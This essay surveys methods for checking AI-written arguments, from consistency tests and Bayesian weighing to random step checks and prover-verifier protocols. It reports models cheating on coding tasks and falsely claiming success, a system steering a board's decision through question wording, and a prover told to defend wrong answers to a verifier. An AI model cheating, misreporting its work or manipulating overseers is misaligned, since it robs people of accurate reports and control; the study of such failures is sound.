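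Consistency is a reasonable clue when choosing between models, but optimizing for it is a poor way to improve a model. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to be more consistent on selected checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but did not reliably become more accurate or do better on the others. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question can pass both the negation and the paraphrase check.

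Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. For each GPT-5.1 forecast, they generated related questions, then compared several ways of reconciling the answers. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

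| Method | Violations of the rule that probabilities add up to 1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained for the task, which also reads the forecaster's reasoning | 86% lower | 9.3% lower |
| A mathematical adjustment to make the forecasts consistent | 100% lower | 2.8% lower |
| A language model with no special training | 100% lower | 4.0% higher |

The last two methods both made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one improved them and the other made them worse. The trained model left some inconsistencies and was the most accurate of the three. When it had no access to the forecaster's reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from re-examining the evidence where the forecasts contradicted each other, as a careful person would if a report's figures disagreed.

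The best argument for consistency tests is that they don't require anyone to know the right answers. Most other ways of measuring a model's errors do, which rules them out for many of the questions people most want help with. Paleka and colleagues, for example, wrote 3,000 checks on questions that nobody can settle until 2028, and could score models on them immediately. As models come to contain more knowledge than their users have, there will be more questions whose answers nobody can grade.

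This argument is sound, but the tests rely on someone knowing how the questions are related. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write many of the related questions and another model call to reject faulty ones. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still thought some might describe a slightly different event, in which case different answers would be correct.

The hospital could use such a test before buying the tool. It would have to wait a year to learn whether the tool prevents 300 missed emergencies, but it could ask the AI system today for the probability of preventing at least 300 and, in a separate session, at least 100. If the second probability were lower, the hospital should not rely on the two estimates together. Even if the answers were consistent, it would still have to find out whether the trial took place.

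## Judging relevance, weight and total support

Suppose checks have shown that the triage report's figures are accurate, its sum is right, and no claim contradicts another. The hospital still has to decide whether the trial bears on its own patients at all (relevance), how strongly the result supports the forecast (weight), and whether the report as a whole gives it good enough reason to buy the tool (total support). A model can give an opinion on all three in seconds, but it is much harder to find out how good that opinion is.

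### What relevance and weight mean

In probability theory, evidence is relevant to a conclusion if learning it should change how probable the conclusion is. Its weight depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false.

For example, a manager starts with a 50% probability that the tool will work at her hospital. She estimates an 80% chance that the trial would have shown the reported fall in missed emergencies if the tool works there, and a 40% chance if it doesn't, since the tool might help only the younger patients in the trial. The result is twice as likely if the tool works at her hospital, so her probability that it does rises to 67%. A colleague who makes the same estimates, except for 70% instead of 40%, reaches only 53%.

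The manager and her colleague both use Bayes' theorem, an exact rule that a program can apply without error. But they disagree about one of the inputs, and its value depends on how the tool works and how the two groups of patients differ.

Definitions in words leave a similar gap. Rocha, Cozman and Villata (2026), in *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation*, describe an existing scheme in which a premise is relevant if it contributes directly to accepting or rejecting the conclusion. The premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to make the conclusion rationally defensible, but the scheme does not define "enough".

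Rocha and colleagues make the question easier to automate by considering only what is in the text. Their system maps the arguments in an essay, scores each one, and calculates the probability that the essay supports its main points and rebuts any counterarguments it contains. They report that its results align well with people's ratings of essays. However, if a hospital report never mentioned false alarms, the system would not count the missing objection against it.

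### Ten tests that share an assumption

Several pieces of evidence are harder to weigh than one, because their total support depends on how they are related. Suppose the triage tool underrates sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in elderly patients. Ten hospitals test the tool, and each test has a 30% chance of missing this fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 6 in a million.

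Now suppose that all ten hospitals count a missed emergency only when the patient comes back to the same hospital. They are assuming that patients who get worse return. If the sickest elderly patients go elsewhere or die at home, all ten tests will miss the fault. With a 10% chance that the assumption is false, the chance that every test misses the fault is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰), or about 1 in 10.

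| Number of tests | Chance that all miss the fault, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with a 10% risk that the shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

After about five tests, more tests of the same kind hardly help. One extra test done by telephoning patients at home, which would not rely on their coming back, would cut the 10% to 3% even if it had a 30% chance of missing the fault. The hospital would therefore gain more by finding the shared assumption than by running more tests of the same kind. None of the ten test reports gives the 10% figure, so someone has to notice the assumption and estimate how likely it is to fail.

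Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem in AI safety research, where ten papers might all depend on one theory of how AI agents behave. Papers can share methods and assumptions, reviewers can share biases, and AI agents that write papers can share training data or even be copies of the same model.

Comparing the papers in pairs would not reveal every connection. For example, three tests might each miss half of all faults, and any two might miss the same quarter of faults, as independent tests would. All three could still miss the same quarter, whereas three independent tests would all miss only an eighth.

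Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering, might help. Each network is a diagram of which pieces of evidence depend on which others, with probabilities attached. A program can calculate the total support from the diagram, but someone has to draw it correctly first. Bowkis and colleagues also consider having an AI agent select a few key papers, which would simplify the calculation but make the reader depend on the agent's judgement.

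### The argument from undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues use these difficulties in a larger argument about plans to have AI agents do the research that is meant to make more powerful AI safe. It has five premises:

1. *Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable AI system is safe.* Researchers cannot give it a real chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They rely on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity.
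2. *Someone has to interpret these measures and combine them.* The aim is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal.
3. *Interpreting and combining them are both hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.* People's judgement of the results is systematically flawed.
4. *The errors that survive review will be the ones that reviewers tend to miss.*
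5. *Experience may come too late to correct them.* A developer might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed a mistake.

They conclude that a developer could have a large, convincing body of research and still be badly wrong about safety, even if no AI system had tried to sabotage the work.

A small calculation illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose a set of papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Four obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain, so the papers contain far fewer errors, but most of those left are subtle. If developers then train a model to win the reviewers' approval, it will learn to avoid obvious errors, but the training will do little to discourage subtle ones.

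The paper gives good evidence that models make errors. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present, so these figures do not show how many get past reviewers. That number is difficult to measure because unnoticed errors cannot be counted. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot, so that the expert's verdict reveals what the non-expert missed.

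They also expect AI agents to make different kinds of mistakes from people, which reviewers may struggle to spot. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". This part of the argument seems weaker, since a strange mistake can also stand out, and reviewers who have heard of this one can search for it.

The hospital is in a better position than the AI developer. It could run the triage tool alongside its nurses for three months, with the nurses still making every decision, and follow up with the patients at home. The first and fifth premises would then no longer hold.

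### Why shared criteria do not settle the choice

People can agree in advance on what makes a case strong and still judge the same case differently. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argues that scientists already share five criteria for a good theory: it is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful in leading to new findings. He argues that reasonable people can apply each criterion differently, and that the criteria often favour different theories.

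For example, chemists could not use accuracy alone to choose between the oxygen theory of burning and the older phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory accounted for why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these mattered more.

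Criteria for judging a theory can conflict, as they did in the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which assumed a stationary Earth when it explained how stones fall. Copernicus's was simpler in one sense, since it needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planet's movement and Ptolemy's needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about the same work in both systems. Copernicus's system was not more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

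In *Scientific Rationality*, Hempel contrasts Kuhn with Rudolf Carnap, who tried to write precise, general rules for how credible the evidence makes a hypothesis. Hempel calls the effort impressive but notes that it did not cover complex theories.

Even a precise rule for combining criteria can fail to pick a winner. Suppose a hospital ranks three triage tools as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
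|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | A | B | C |
| False alarms | B | C | A |
| Price | C | A | B |

If the hospital prefers whichever tool does better on two of the three criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha used a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to argue more generally that no method that meets certain reasonable conditions can turn such separate rankings into one overall ranking. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion instead of ranking the theories. Grades carry more information than ranks, so a rule can combine them, but scientists may still disagree about which grades to give.

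Some answers are still better than others. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* criticises the practice of calling such criteria "values", because two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong. Whether the tool will work at this hospital is a fact, so if two people disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, even though no rule can derive the answer from the trial report. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, defends the view that scientific norms are reliable ways of reaching the truth, but still thinks people need judgement to decide which norms are relevant and how much each should count.

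### Can a model take over the judgement?

People arguably can't delegate such judgements yet, because they have no agreed criterion for how much a piece of evidence should count and so can't measure how often a model is wrong. A model might already weigh evidence better than most hospital managers, but a hospital would have trouble telling it apart from a model that merely writes convincingly.

One objection is that people also judge without rules. Few hospitals ask a senior doctor for a measured error rate before they take her advice. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. But he adds that researchers disagree about which existing work on AI alignment is good, so the human standard is not very secure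 either. It would be unfair to demand a measured error rate from the model while assuming that the doctor's is low.

A model can also learn from examples without anyone writing down the rule, as it does when it learns to recognise a bus. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* extends this to philosophy, arguing that people presumably know some things about it and that an AI system could plausibly mimic whatever gives them that knowledge. The difficulty is choosing the examples. If everyone who picks them gives too much weight to famous journals, the model will learn to do the same.

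Developers could instead train a model on a related task with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also learns to design an experiment that would reveal dishonesty. To check whether it has, they need to recognise a good experiment, but they used the related task because they could not do this well enough.

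Carlsmith gives a more detailed reason for optimism. He divides research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether a number improves. In what he calls normal science, they interpret experiments and test their interpretations with more experiments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a weak one of judging conceptual research.

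Much alignment research resembles normal science, and Carlsmith expects AI systems to become trustworthy at that part sooner than at the conceptual part. They could then run many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. Some would test which procedures help people judge difficult claims correctly. Others would study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, or what happens inside the model as it reasons. Carlsmith leaves open how much these experiments would help.

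Critics reply that nobody can check philosophical competence itself. Experiments can identify procedures that help people find known answers, but philosophy has few known answers to test against, and a system might learn to produce arguments that people merely find hard to refute. Omissions are a particular problem because, although a reader can inspect any gap a model finds, a model's failure to find one doesn't show that the argument is complete.

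Carlsmith accepts part of this in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He observes that predictions about the future can eventually turn out right or wrong, but philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets such feedback. A consensus among philosophers might be mistaken. He still expects experiments to help, which seems reasonable for questions such as how well medical trials predict results elsewhere, because we do get those results, but the critics' reply has much more force for ethics.

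### Model judges and human judges

Researchers have measured some narrower abilities, such as judging debate speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 language models with people as judges of 631 speeches, which averaged about 600 words and covered 76 topics. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automated systems produced the others, sometimes by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

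Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave lower scores. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches written by people an average of about 4, close to the human raters' score, but gave speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the raters' average for those speeches. If a reader accepts every argument that scores above a fixed mark, model and human scores can therefore lead to different decisions even when the rankings are similar.

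This measures performance on a fuzzy task, but only as agreement with the average rater, who was judging a speech rather than the truth of its conclusion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The best model judges also scored speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. That may mean that GPT-4.1 argues better, or that model judges are biased towards text written by models.

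*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to weighing a whole case. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for each question. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

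The agents did the engineering without human help, except for one software fault that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, solved computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The paper that scored 1 was about a kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data the model was built for. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The failed experiments were real and relevant to the conclusion, but gave it far too little support.

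The agent's own AI reviewer had made almost the same objection. In both projects, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight. When a reviewer questioned the basis of a study, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed their claims. They also paid too much attention to the most lenient external AI reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

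The AI reviewer that the agents consulted most accepted none of their drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision. This does not show that it could recognise poor research, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors who graded them had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced many of the same failures. The result is good evidence that the agents lacked a skill in mid-2026, but it gives little reason to think later models will lack it too.

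### Skill and authority

A more skilful model would not settle claim 4 of the triage argument, that the benefit outweighs the extra false alarms. Suppose a model could predict from the hospital board's past decisions, with a known accuracy of 95%, how the board would weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. The board could still reasonably insist on making the decision itself, because it might want to depart from its past choices and because patients and staff can hold it responsible for the result.

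Carlsmith suggests that some ethical questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, may have no objectively correct answer. People might want an AI system to extend their existing moral practices to such questions in a way they would endorse. Different people would endorse different ways, so someone has to decide whose approach the system should follow.

Asking people directly does not always solve this. Carlsmith describes a system that can predict how people's answers will change with the way it presents a question. For instance, the board might say yes to "Would you accept ten false alarms to catch one emergency?" and no to "Would you let 3,000 false alarms a year delay other patients?", although both describe the same tool. A system that predicted this could determine the answer by choosing the wording, while the board believed it had decided for itself.

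A board can also delegate a value judgement. It could tell a program to reject any tool that causes more than five extra false alarms for each emergency it catches, and the program could apply that limit to every new tool without further help. The board would have the authority to set the limit and change it later. It could also authorise a model to decide which of two conflicting trials to believe, but that would not make the model any better at deciding.

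## Choosing which argument and which step to check, and how many

The checks described so far apply once someone has chosen an argument to check. An AI system can write dozens of reports in the time a hospital manager takes to read one, so she also has to choose which report to check, which of its steps to test, and when to stop.

### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

In July 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes his argument at length. It has roughly these premises:

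1. *Readers cannot judge every text on its merits.* They have limited time, and they miss nuances even slightly outside their own field.
2. *They therefore need evidence about the evidence.* Anything that indicates how good a text is likely to be helps them decide whether to read it and how closely to check it.
3. *That an expert wrote the text is evidence of this kind.* An expert's choice of words reflects knowledge that the expert may be unable to state.
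4. *A text from a language model lacks this evidence, even if an expert approved it afterwards.* People easily accept an approximate word on the page that they would not have chosen themselves.

Schwitzgebel concludes that machine-written text deserves less attention, and that journals, which exist partly to certify work as worth reading, should not publish it. He accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but his claim is about what readers should do before they know whether it is sound.

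Several philosophers objected in the comments. Matthew Braham asked whether an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would not be worth reading. Another commenter, Kris Rhodes, replied that the relevant case is a computer that *claims* to have a proof. Rhodes seems right, because a reader who knew the proof was correct would not need evidence about its quality. Braham's later example works better. A mathematician had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and other mathematicians began checking it. A specific counterexample takes little time to check, so it hardly matters who found it.

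Dale Miller accepted that authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper, but thought it adds little once a leading journal has published the paper, because publication is such strong evidence itself. That helps the journal's readers more than its editors, who must choose which submissions to send out for review. Eli Alshanetsky objects that nobody can publicly verify who wrote a text, so a ban would depend on authors' promises and editors' hunches. Software may weaken this objection, since the leading models in Desai and colleagues' test could usually identify a text's origin. But an editor who relied on them would still wrongly accuse some authors.

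An editor may not need to know whether AI wrote an article. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Graham Harman writes that the articles he suspects AI wrote have faults that would lead him to reject them from a human author too. In one recent case, at least half the sentences were essentially lists of terms. But Harman had to read the article to discover this, and Schwitzgebel wants to save readers that time. Harman would also be less likely to suspect good AI-written articles.

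The third and fourth premises are claims about how good experts and models are, so they can go out of date. A hospital could test them on old reports whose quality it now knows. If 30% of the consultants' reports had been worth a day of checking and only 10% of the AI system's, a manager with ten free days would do better to check the consultants' reports. If the figure for a later model rose to 40%, the manager would do better to check that model's reports instead.

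The number of reports also matters. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter, describes a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to solve open problems correctly, but only about ten were worth reading. The account is second-hand, and the person's standard for "worth reading" is unknown. If the figures are right, a mathematician who received all 1,000 papers would have to look at about 100 to find one worth reading. Receiving only the best ten would be much more useful, but the mathematician could not judge from them how often the model succeeds.

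### What selection does to evidence

The same problem affects any check on an argument that someone has selected. Suppose an AI system argues that the triage tool will prevent at least 100 missed emergencies a year. The manager runs a check on the argument. Such an argument passes the check with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. This one passes, which is five times as likely if the claim is true, so if she thought the claim was 50% likely before the check, she should now think it is 83% likely.

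Now suppose the system had made 20 independent attempts to argue for the claim, and showed her one selected because it would pass. If the claim is true, at least one of the 20 was almost certain to pass. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The evidence favours truth by only 1.14 to 1, and her probability should rise from 50% to 53%.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes, if the claim is true | The same, if it is false | Ratio | Her probability afterwards |
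|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 to 1 | 61% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% | 1.14 to 1 | 53% |

The argument she reads could be identical in all four rows, so she can't tell which row she is in by studying it more closely. She needs to know how many attempts the system made and how many passed. About 10 of the 20 should pass if the claim is true, and about 2 if it is false. Learning that 10 had passed would give the manager overwhelming evidence for the claim, and learning that only 2 had passed would give her strong evidence against it.

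This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the system had reworded one argument 20 times, all the versions would probably pass or fail together. Choosing among them would then do little damage, but she would also learn little from how many passed.

Selection has a different effect when the attempts reach different answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers to a question and submit one that a checker accepts. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 27% chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 14% chance of producing an accepted wrong one, so 66% of accepted answers are right. More attempts make the system more likely to have an answer to submit, but if it picks at random from the accepted answers, it will be right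 at most 66% of the time.

Real checkers have similar limits. Given enough attempts, an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Its most common answer was right for only about 43% of them, however many attempts it made. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already described such a limit for code checked with imperfect tests.

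The ceiling is lower for harder questions. When few of a model's answers are right, even a fairly good checker can pass more wrong answers than right ones, as with Aletheia's solutions to the Erdős problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model made repeated attempts at mathematics problems. The study grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before an answer passed, and human experts rechecked a sample of the answers that passed. Answers that had taken more attempts were wrong more often. Model judges that rechecked the same kind of sample underestimated how often the answers were wrong.

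### Ranking the claims

Once the manager has chosen a report, a program can help her decide which claims to check first. It needs to know how likely each claim is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how long the check would take. Suppose the triage report also makes these two claims:

- *The tool costs $200,000 a year.* There is a 20% chance that this leaves out $100,000 in fees, and a check would take one hour.
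- *The tool works as well for elderly patients as for others.* There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case the hospital would miss 20 more emergencies a year. A check would take 20 hours.

On average, an unchecked error in the first claim would cost $20,000 a year, and an error in the second would cause two missed emergencies. The program cannot compare these losses until someone enters how much the hospital would spend to avoid one missed emergency. If that amount is more than $10,000, the second claim has the larger expected loss. But the second check takes 20 times as long, so if the program ranks claims by the loss avoided per hour of checking, the second comes first only if the amount is more than $200,000.

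The hospital could measure some of these inputs. It could record how long checks take and have a model predict which claims in old reports turned out to be wrong. A program can also work out which errors would affect the conclusion. If the hospital had 9,500 patients instead of 10,000, the report's method would give 285 prevented emergencies instead of 300, and the hospital would probably make the same decision. If the percentages were shares of real emergencies instead of all patients, the figure could be 30, and the hospital might decide differently.

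A developer could instead train a model on the claims that professional fact-checkers have chosen to investigate. The model would learn their priorities as well as their skill, and those priorities may not suit other users. A newspaper might reasonably choose a politician's remark that millions of people heard, but a hospital needs to choose the claim that could most affect its patients.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a system in which a model chooses which step to check. One model, the prover, answers a question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims that the answer depends on. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the subclaim that seems "most suspicious or least-justified". If the verifier challenges a subclaim, the prover defends it or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again.

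This rule ranks claims only by how doubtful they look, so it could put a poorly supported detail ahead of a confidently stated error that would overturn the conclusion. The prover's replies can also influence what the verifier asks next, so a misleading prover might steer the questions away from its weakest point. Choosing steps at random prevents this, because nothing the prover writes can affect which step is checked.

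### Checking steps at random

Random checks work well when errors are common. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and 100 of them are wrong. The chance that 29 randomly chosen steps are all correct is slightly less than 5%, so 29 checks will find an error at least 95% of the time. The number rises quickly as errors become rarer:

| Wrong steps among 1,000 | Random checks needed to find one with 95% probability |
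|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

These figures assume that the checker never picks the same step twice and recognises every error. If the checker recognised only 60% of errors, the first case would take about 49 checks instead of 29.

Whether random sampling is sound therefore depends on how many errors it would take to ruin the argument. If a report lists 1,000 hospitals that use the tool, one mistaken entry hardly matters, and a random sample of 29 would probably reveal whether the list is badly unreliable. In a mathematical proof of 1,000 steps, one wrong step can invalidate the result, and a reader who checked 29 steps at random would have a 97% chance of missing it. For such arguments, the reader would need to check nearly every step or find a better way to locate the error, such as having an opponent point to it or sampling in a way that fits the argument's structure.

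Random checks also need a complete list to draw from. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an AI system that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser writes down every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, before asking the system anything, so its answers cannot change what the organiser might check. Any conflict breaks at least one requirement on the list, so the organiser knows the minimum chance that a random check will find it.

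The triage report has no such list for its forecast. The manager could check a random sample of the report's claims, but if the report leaves out that the trial excluded elderly patients, she could check every claim and still miss the problem.

For some claims, a well-designed check can catch even a single error half the time. For example, a test published by Rusins Freivalds in 1977 can check whether an AI system has multiplied two large grids of numbers correctly. The checker flips a coin for each column of the answer and, in every row, adds up the entries in the columns that came up heads. The checker then calculates what those sums should be from the two original grids, without multiplying them in full. If a single entry is wrong, the sums will differ whenever its column comes up heads. If several entries are wrong, the test still catches the mistake at least half the time. Repeating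 the test with new coin flips gives the checker another chance to catch a mistake.

### When enough checks have passed

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use checks like these in a procedure for deciding whether to accept a claim from a language model. The model is the prover, and a person with limited time is the verifier. The review works as follows:

1. *Set the limits.* The person chooses an acceptable risk of accepting a false claim, such as 5%, and a maximum number of rounds.
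2. *Choose a check.* The person decides what to ask, and the model supplies the details needed to check it.
3. *Carry it out.* If the check fails, the person rejects the claim immediately.
4. *Add up the evidence.* The evidence starts at 1. If a check would pass a false claim at most half the time, each pass multiplies the evidence by 2. A weaker check multiplies it by less.
5. *Stop.* The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1 divided by the acceptable risk, which is 20 for a risk of 5%. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects it.

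If each check passes a false claim at most half the time, each pass doubles the evidence, so five passes raise it from 1 to 32, which is enough. Asking the model to clarify something uses up a round but adds no evidence.

The procedure also allows for human error. Let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. Even if every incorrectly performed check passes, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9, this bound is 0.55, and the person needs six passes instead of five.

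Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about the procedure. The first is that, if the limits on each check are correct, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is no higher than the chosen risk, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. This holds because a false claim cannot gain evidence on average. If it passes a check half the time, for example, its evidence doubles when it passes and drops to zero when it fails. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

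The second theorem applies to true claims and assumes that the model is honest. In each round, the model has some chance of giving an adequate answer, and the person has some chance of performing the check correctly. The chance that the person accepts the claim is at least the product of all these chances, provided enough evidence can build up before the rounds run out.

Extra checks therefore protect against false claims but also give true claims more opportunities to fail. In this simplified illustration, each check passes a false claim half the time, and a true claim survives each round with probability 0.95:

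| Checks that must all pass | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 86% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 81% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

No number of these checks would let through at most 5% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. Meeting the first target takes at least five checks, and with five, fewer than 80% of true claims pass. Making the checks easier to perform would help more than changing their number. If a true claim passed each check with probability 0.98, 90% of true claims would pass all five.

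For the same reason, several small checks can sometimes do better than one complete check. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices in full with performing five of Freivalds' checks, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The full multiplication would catch any error if performed correctly, but they assume a person might get it wrong 6.2% of the time, so it misses the first target. The five small checks meet both targets, with a guarantee of accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. The result depends on how tiring each task is assumed to be. When the researchers halved the assumed burden of the full multiplication, it also met both targets.

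The conference schedule has no such check. If it has 100 requirements, a single random check may have only a 1% chance of finding a conflict, so each pass adds little evidence. The procedure would need 332 passes to accept a schedule if the person checking performs 90% of checks correctly. If the organiser had time for only 20, the procedure would reject every schedule, including those without conflicts. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less work, although mistakes in those checks would still matter.

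The organiser can follow up suspicious answers, as long as each round has a known chance of using a random check instead. But only the random checks have a guaranteed chance of finding a conflict. If random checks made up a fifth of the rounds, the organiser would need 1,663 passes.

The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim, so the selection problem returns when a model submits several. If a model submitted 20 wrong products, and each had a 3.1% chance of passing five of Freivalds' checks, the chance that at least one would pass all five would be 47%. A reviewer who expected up to 20 submissions could keep the overall risk below 5% by requiring each to pass nine checks, but in the simplified illustration a true claim would then pass all nine only 63% of the time.

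### Using models as the checks

If a manager gets her five passes by asking five language models whether the triage forecast is sound, the theorems apply only if each model has a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. That limit must also still hold after the other models have passed the claim. Iyengar's data suggest that this second condition often fails. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight model judges. If five judges have already accepted a wrong answer, the sixth will probably accept it too.

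Adding judges can even reduce accuracy. Suppose one judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a majority of many judges accepts 95% and 45%. If half the answers are right, 69% of the answers the single judge accepts are right, compared with 68% for the majority. Iyengar shows that, with enough attempts, extra judges reduce accuracy whenever they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened with the real judges on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

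Someone with a sample of questions and their correct answers can measure these effects in advance. Iyengar's SPLIT method uses such a sample to decide how to divide a budget between more attempts, different models and more checks. On new questions, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested fell short by at least 2.5 points in some setting. The right number of checks varies from case to case, but a program can calculate it when there is a sample with known answers.

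Zhang and colleagues also report simulations with models in both roles, using the system from *Trust but Verify*. They counted an answer as accepted only if the prover never changed it. On 198 questions from the hardest part of GPQA, acceptance was a useful sign for two of the three pairs of models:

| Prover and verifier | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
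| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |

The gap for the Gemini pair was small enough to be due to chance. The two papers also give different figures for the Claude pair. Sedoc and colleagues reported that the verifier accepted 77% of answers and that 84.2% of the accepted answers were right. In the later paper, those figures were 55% and 93.5%, so neither set should count as a precise estimate.

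In two further tests, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences in one test and 9.1% in the other, where the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to stay convincing. The difference could be due to chance, and other forms of deception might work better.

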